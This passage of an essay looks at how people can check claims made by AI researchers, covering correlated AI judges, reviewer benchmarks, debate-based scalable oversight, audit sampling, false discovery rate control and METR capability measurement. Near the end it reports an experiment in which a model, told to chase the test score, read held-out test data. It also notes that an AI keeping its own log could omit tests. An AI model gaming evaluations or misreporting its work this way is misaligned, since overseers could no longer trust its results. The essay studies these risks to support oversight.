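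Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the information in a panel's votes. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, by the same formula that Kamitani and Shirakawa use for research results.

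The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. With similarly correlated errors, a panel of any size would provide the equivalent of at most about 2.6 independent votes. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

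These questions are far simpler than judging a research paper, and many were ones on which people disagreed, so the correlation for research claims could be higher or lower. But if it were also 0.39 for the two reviewers in the earlier example, separately among true claims and among false ones, the second reviewer would give less than half of the improvement that an independent one would:

| Second reviewer | True claims passed | False claims passed | Share true |
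|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Makes identical mistakes | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Errors correlated at 0.39 | 169 | 82 | 67% |
| Independent | 162 | 32 | 84% |

Repeated review by the same few models can also miss an error every time. Nie and colleagues describe a mistake in an early version of a number theory paper that was missed by human review and by 12 rounds of AI review with two leading models. Their own method, which searches for errors differently, found it.

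### AI reviewers tested on research claims

The benchmark *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tests whether teams of AI agents can lower the false discovery rate of AI-generated claims by criticising and trying to disprove them. It used five models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements about whether ideas were new. The teams rejected or withheld judgement on many more true claims, often by answering "Uncertain". In many conditions no claims passed, so the false discovery rate was undefined.

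An "Uncertain" verdict is better than a wrong one, but people still have to check the claim. GPT-5.4 instead called nearly every claim valid, and 75% of the claims it passed were false. Every model's false discovery rate rose when it repeatedly refined its own answers.

Other tests found that AI reviewers were too generous by default. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 leading models to judge the methods in 1,099 real research proposals. With standard instructions, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. In the earlier example, a reviewer who passed 74% of false claims and every true one would raise the share of true claims only from 20% to 25%. Stricter instructions reduced the false approvals but made the models reject many more sound proposals. The soundness labels came from human reviewers' opinions, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may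 have been reasonable disagreements.

AI reviewers can also be too harsh. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested the checks that AI researchers use to decide whether an idea is original. The first version of the AI Scientist rejected 52% of ideas that researchers later published. A checker that compared each claim in a proposal separately with earlier work had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, compared with 11.8% when it read the most similar abstracts instead. This is some evidence that splitting a judgement into parts helps.

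People can also mislead AI review tools, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

### Saving experts from reading bad proofs

An AI checker that can't be trusted to approve claims may still be useful for rejecting the worst ones. Nie and colleagues designed a method for this and tested it on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language:

1. An AI system splits a proof into parts and looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part.
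2. A second AI system examines each suspected error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. If it confirms a serious error often enough, the method rejects the proof. Experts read the rest.

The method is designed to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of correct ones, such as 5%. At that limit, simple voting by one model rejected 36% of the wrong proofs in a set of research-level problems, while the new method rejected 58%. On average across the tests, the new method sent experts 46% fewer wrong proofs than voting did. After further training of the system that examines suspected errors, the reduction rose to 57%.

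If p is the share of submitted proofs that are correct, the number an expert has to read for each correct one is

**1 + [(1 − p) × share of wrong proofs passed] / [p × share of correct proofs passed]**

If one proof in five is correct, voting leaves an expert with 3.7 proofs to read for each correct one, and the new method leaves 2.8. If one in a hundred is correct, the figures are about 68 and 45. The method saves a lot of work in the second case, but the expert still reads about 44 wrong proofs for each correct one.

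These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds using the same problems they tested the method on. They used weaker models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they tried, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

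Nobody has shown that the method works as well for empirical research. A serious error in a proof is usually visible in its text, but a paper that leaves out 19 failed analyses may contain no visible error.

### When critics and debates help

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested an AI critic on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One AI system proposed an answer and argued for it, the critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker system judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic made the judge clearly more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In the earlier example, if a critic reduced the share of false claims that pass from 20% to 12% and true claims still passed at the same rate, 65% of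 the passed claims would be true instead of 53%.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's assessment instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough. The explanation for when critics help is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

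People may benefit from debates too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing only one AI system argue for a true or false answer didn't help. When groups decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

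Those are useful gains, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Both gains had a p-value of 0.028, which is weak evidence. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance.

Weak judges may do better with a less adversarial format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

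Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured that gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. The paper modelled a chain in which a trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. With a 400-point gap between the first system and the last, it estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, the best result among the four kinds of oversight tested. Success became less likely with larger gaps. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, so improving the judge may help more than lengthening the debate.

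### AI agents that repeat published work

AI agents can also check a paper by repeating the work instead of judging the text. The company K-Dense considers running the analysis solved, judging the result partly solved, and access to the data and code blocked. Its assessment may be too favourable to AI, but the access problem is well documented. In the SCORE project, even a perfect AI agent could have rerun the analysis for only about a quarter of the papers without asking anyone for data.

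An agent could design its own analysis to answer the original question, as SCORE's human analysts did, instead of rerunning the original analysis. The human analysts reached the original conclusion about three-quarters of the time. Five copies of one AI model might agree more often simply because they make the same choices.

AI agents could do more where new data keep arriving. When a new round of NHANES data came out, an agent could immediately test a previously published link on the new participants, at little cost. That would be a real replication, and it could expose many chance findings. But replicating a link between vitamin D and depression wouldn't show whether vitamin D affects depression, because the same differences in diet and income would probably produce the link again. In cancer biology, an agent would still need a laboratory to repeat an experiment.

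## Where to spend scarce human checks on AI research

Even if AI reviewers sort the claims, people will have time to check only some of them. Suppose an AI researcher reports 1,000 claims a month, of which 200 are false, and people can check 50. Assume for now that a check always gives the right answer.

### Choosing 50 claims out of 1,000

People could pick the 50 at random. If 10 fail, the error rate is about 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The checkers can correct those 10 errors, but about 190 unidentified errors remain among the 950 unchecked claims.

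The precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the number of checks. If the AI researcher reported 10,000 claims a month, 50 random checks would measure its error rate just as well, but about 1,990 errors would go unfound. After six months, 60 failures in 300 checks would narrow the interval to 16–25%, as long as nobody had changed the AI system in the meantime.

If a month's audit checks 50 of 1,000 claims and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 60 false claims a month. The audit also has a 60% chance of missing a serious flaw that affects 10 of the 1,000 claims.

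People could instead check the claims on which most later work depends. Suppose 50 claims support 40 later results each, and another 950 support one each. If a fifth of each group is false, checking the 50 heavily used claims finds 10 errors, the same number that 50 random checks would find on average. But those 10 errors would have affected 400 later results, compared with about 30 for the errors found at random. A new claim has no later work yet, so people would have to guess which claims will matter, or check a claim once a certain number of other projects start to use it.

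A third option is to check the claims that an AI reviewer flags as doubtful. The reviewer in the earlier example passed 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Here it would flag 240 claims, 160 of them false, so checking 50 of the flagged claims would find about 33 errors. It would also pass 40 false claims, and people who checked only flagged claims would never find them. If the reviewer and the AI researcher tend to make the same mistakes, those 40 could include the errors that people most need to know about.

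Targeted checks also can't measure overall reliability. A checker who saw 33 failures in 50 targeted checks might conclude that 66% of the AI researcher's claims were false. If the checker got better at spotting errors, the failure rate would rise even though the research was no worse.

It is possible to get some of both benefits. People could check 25 of the doubted claims and 25 of the others, choosing at random within each group. They would expect to find about 17 errors in the doubted group and one in the other. Scaling each failure rate up to the size of its group gives

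**(17/25 × 240) + (1/25 × 760) ≈ 194 errors**

which is close to the true 200. This finds nearly twice as many errors as 50 purely random checks, and the estimate is typically off by about 40 claims instead of 55. If the AI reviewer turned out to be useless, the estimate would be less precise but still valid.

| How people spend 50 checks | Errors found | Later results those errors would affect | Measures the overall error rate |
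|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| On the most-used claims | 10 | 400 | No |
| On claims the AI reviewer doubts | 33 | 100 | No |
| 25 doubted, 25 not doubted | 18 | 50 | Yes |

The table assumes that the reviewer's doubts have nothing to do with how much later work depends on a claim.

Real checks make mistakes. If each check is a replication with a power of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.05, a fifth of the true claims will fail and a few of the false ones will pass. If 20% of the claims are false, about 35% of the checks will fail. Checkers can correct for this if they know their error rates, which they can measure by including some claims they already know to be true or false. They should also wait until the AI researcher has submitted its claims before choosing which to check, so that it can't take more care over those claims than the rest.

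### Rules that reduce the need for checks

A complete log would record every test the AI researcher runs, including those it abandons. Readers of the 28 NHANES papers on depression couldn't tell how many factors researchers had tried, but they could have counted them in such a log. The software that runs the experiments should write the log, because an AI researcher that keeps its own could leave tests out.

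With a log and a random audit, people can also estimate the prior odds that a hypothesis is true, which researchers in human fields have had to guess. Suppose the log records 10,000 tests and 575 positive results, and an audit finds that 14% of the positives are true. That makes about 80 true findings, so if power is 0.8, about 100 of the 10,000 hypotheses were true, or one in 100. People can then set the significance threshold to match the prior odds, as geneticists did. For the odds that a positive result is true to be 10 to 1, this AI researcher would need a threshold of about 0.0008.

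Retesting a chosen method on untouched data protects against choosing one that only did well by luck. The best of 20 useless versions of a method has a 64% chance of passing a significance test at the 0.05 level on the data used to choose it, but only a 5% chance on data set aside beforehand.

Unchecked claims can also carry a provisional label. This matters most when AI systems build on one another's work. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. If the label passes to everything that depends on an unchecked claim, people can see how much of a conclusion rests on unchecked work.

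### Controlling the false discovery rate as results arrive

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction needs all the p-values before it can accept any result. An AI researcher tests one idea, looks at the result and then chooses the next, perhaps without ever stopping. Methods for online control of the false discovery rate decide on each result as it arrives, without knowing how many more will follow. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, builds one of these methods, called LORD, into software for AI researchers. It treats the risk of false positives as a budget:

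1. People choose a target for the false discovery rate, such as 5%, and set aside part of it as a starting budget. In the example below this is a tenth of the target, or 0.005.
2. Before each test, the software calculates a significance threshold from the starting budget and the timing of earlier discoveries.
3. A result counts as a discovery if its p-value is at or below that threshold.
4. Each discovery adds 0.045 to the budget, which the software spreads over later tests. Without new discoveries, the threshold keeps falling.

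The threshold for test number t is

**γ(t) × starting budget + (target − starting budget) × [sum of γ(t − d) over earlier discoveries]**

where d is the number of the test that produced each discovery, and γ is a fixed list of shrinking fractions that add up to no more than 1. The list begins 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099. If test 1 produces a discovery, the threshold for test 2 is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535, or 0.00247.

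Sargsyan illustrates this with an AI researcher that tries five ways to improve a program for classifying wines. The p-values are made up to show how the method works.

| Test | Change to the program | p-value | Threshold | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New type of model | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Rescaling the measurements | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | Adjusting a penalty on complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
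| 4 | Another type of model | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Dropping some measurements | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

With a fixed threshold of 0.05, test 2 would also have counted as a discovery.

The method works because each false hypothesis produces a false discovery with a probability equal to its threshold. The expected number of false discoveries is therefore the sum of the thresholds the software assigns to false hypotheses. The formula keeps the sum of all thresholds at or below 5% of the number of discoveries, or 0.05 if there are none.

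In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, a fixed threshold of 0.05 detected 64% of the real effects (about 128), but 41% of its findings were false (about 90). LORD reduced the false share to 1.1%, on average less than one false finding, but detected only 29% of the real effects (58).

Seventy true findings is a lot to lose, but people don't have to throw away the results that LORD rejects. About 160 results passed the fixed threshold but not LORD's, and about 44% of them were true. An AI researcher could report these results as provisional, and people could check them instead of the 58 that are almost certainly right.

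### What the guarantee depends on

Sargsyan's guarantee requires four things:

- The statistical test must be valid, so that a false hypothesis gives a p-value below 0.01, for example, no more than 1% of the time.
- Each threshold must depend only on earlier results.
- A false hypothesis's p-value must be independent of earlier decisions.
- The software must never spend more than its budget, even through rounding errors.

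The software enforces the rules about thresholds and spending by preventing any test from running without updating the budget. Independence is harder to enforce because an AI researcher chooses each new idea after seeing how the last one did. If it keeps testing ideas on the same data, it will gradually adapt to that data's quirks. Sargsyan therefore gives each hypothesis its own fresh portion of the held-out data, so with 100 hypotheses, each gets only about a hundredth of it.

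The budget cannot detect an invalid test. The original version of the software used a common test that treats overlapping pieces of data as if they were independent. When there was no real difference, this test gave a false positive 37% of the time instead of 5%. In a real run of the wine example, three of the five changes had p-values below 0.0001 on this test and easily passed LORD's thresholds. With a valid test on fresh data, their p-values were between 0.13 and 1.0, and none passed. The valid test could still find real effects with enough data. On a larger problem, it found all three real improvements and neither of the two false ones.

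Sargsyan also notes that the budget can't detect unfair comparisons. An AI researcher could test its method against an artificially weak alternative, which would make almost any method look like an improvement.

Other methods do not require independence. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested AI agents that look for patterns in another AI model's behavior, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for a cat in a kitchen. Without statistical control, between 40% and 95% of the patterns the agents reported were false.

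Madras and colleagues then had the agents use half of their queries to look for patterns and the other half to test them. They turned each p-value into an e-value, which is like the payout from a $1 bet that there is an effect. If there is none, the bet returns $1 or less on average, so a large payout is evidence of a real pattern. With a target of 10% and 20 candidate patterns, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, but ten findings need only 20 each. The method works even if the patterns are related to one another.

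The filter brought the share of false discoveries close to the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues got more true discoveries from a version of the filter that adjusts to the number of patterns the agents test.

Some automated research already uses online control. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses SAFFRON, which counts large p-values to estimate how many of the tested hypotheses are false, and adjusts its threshold accordingly.

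### Capping output or charging for checks

Another approach is to reduce the number of claims until people can keep up, which is the aim of arXiv's limit on submissions. If the AI researcher in the example could report only 50 claims a month, people could check them all. They would confirm about 40 true claims if the AI chose the 50 at random, and more if it chose its best. But the other 760 or so true claims would appear late or not at all.

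How much a claim needs checking depends on what people would do with it. A programmer can try a technique that has an 80% chance of working and drop it if it fails, but a hospital shouldn't start a drug trial on the same odds. This is a reason to limit how many claims count as established, rather than how many an AI researcher may report.

Authors could instead pay for checking. A flat fee would cover the cost, but authors would pay the same for true and false claims. A deposit that authors lose when a claim fails a check would discourage doubtful claims in particular. Suppose an author gains $100 from each claim, people check 5% of claims at random, and the author loses $10,000 if the claim fails. A claim with probability p of being true then costs the author 500 × (1 − p) dollars on average, so it is worth reporting only if p is above 80%.

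That calculation holds only if checks are perfect. If checks wrongly reject a fifth of true claims, even reporting a claim that is certainly true costs the author $100 on average, which cancels out the gain. A deposit that looks reasonable could therefore stop careful authors from reporting anything, so its size would have to allow for the checks' error rate.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes making checking easier rather than imposing caps or fees. The effort of writing a plausible paper once served as a filter, which AI has weakened. Ma thinks better AI won't be enough to fix this, because paper mills can keep using unreliable systems as long as plausible papers bring rewards.

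Much of the work of checking a paper is finding out what supports what. Authors know the structure of their argument, but they write it as prose, so every reader has to reconstruct it. Ma wants authors to publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer could then check one claim without reading everything else, and attach an objection to the exact part of the argument that seems weak. Ma's prototype also automatically warns of problems, for example when an author has marked a claim as supported but linked no evidence to it.

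Whether a blueprint saves work overall depends on how many people check the paper. Suppose it takes 10 hours to make and saves each checker two hours. It then saves time only if more than five people check the paper, and most papers don't get that many. If AI does most of the work of making the blueprint, as Ma expects, fewer checkers are needed. But then a careless author can also produce one with almost no effort, so blueprints make checking easier without restoring the old filter.

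Ma acknowledges that people could fabricate plausible blueprints, and that an author could hide the hardest part of an argument inside one vague step. Journals might also require blueprints without saving reviewers much time. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers find more errors with a blueprint.

### How AI researchers differ from human ones

An AI researcher doesn't need publications to get a job, and it has no reputation to lose by reporting that an idea failed. People can also make it record everything it does, which would be very hard to ask of a human laboratory.

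An AI researcher's volume of work also makes it easier to audit. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, some careless laboratories were lucky enough to escape the penalties for failed replications. An AI researcher that reports 1,000 claims a month can't rely on such luck. If 20% of its claims are false, the chance that 50 randomly checked claims are all true is about one in 70,000.

But training that rewards results for looking good to a reviewer can give an AI system something like a career incentive. Sargsyan's experiment shows how much an AI model's conduct can depend on what people ask for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs to solve a prediction problem, and its instructions gave the location of a file of held-out test data. With ordinary instructions, none of its programs tried to open the file. When the instructions rewarded only the test score and told the model to use any test data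 it could find, every working program read the file.

This suggests that rules in a prompt are poor protection. It isn't evidence that the model would cheat on its own initiative, because it was following explicit instructions. When Sargsyan ran the same programs in an environment that didn't contain the file, none of them could read it. This barrier isn't yet part of the main software, which only avoids passing the test data to the AI's code. No such barrier can hide a public dataset that the model can get elsewhere.

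One flaw can also recur in thousands of reports, because every copy of an AI researcher might use the same bad test, while in a human field only a few laboratories might use it. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, a valid test with a power of 0.8 gave 45 false findings and a false discovery rate of 36%. If the AI researcher used the faulty test with the 37% false alarm rate, it would report about 333 false findings, and the false discovery rate would rise to 81%.

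Shared flaws are also easier to fix. If eight of the ten failures in a random audit come from the same faulty test, that test probably caused about 160 of the 200 errors that month. People can search the log for every claim that relied on it, correct the test and rerun the analyses. In the protein databases, by contrast, correcting one label left its copies unchanged. When claims share a logged source of error, finding out why one failed may therefore be more useful than checking another.

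Developers also replace AI systems often. A new version may have new flaws, so checkers can't rely much on an audit of the old version and have to measure again.

### Measuring AI research ability is getting harder

An audit needs people who can tell whether the work is right, and this takes more time and skill as AI systems take on longer and harder work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the same problem when it measures what they can do. Its measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

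At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If checking a task took as long as doing it, 50 checks of 27-hour tasks would occupy about eight people full time for a month. A year later, 50 checks of tasks ten times as long would occupy about 85 people. Checking is often quicker than doing the work, but checking time would still grow tenfold unless people found faster ways to check.

To measure a time horizon, METR also needs to time people doing the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had often estimated the human times for its longest tasks instead of measuring them. Claude Opus 4.6 had also solved so much of the test that its estimated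 time horizon of about 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including for tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

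These figures mostly describe work that a computer can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks with less easily checked answers may not have sped up as much. METR's November report included some such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. People have to score these tasks using their own judgement, so measuring progress on them takes expert time that is also needed for checking research.

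The difficulty remains even inside an AI company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access tried to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that they thought AI might have doubled the pace of progress. But much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.
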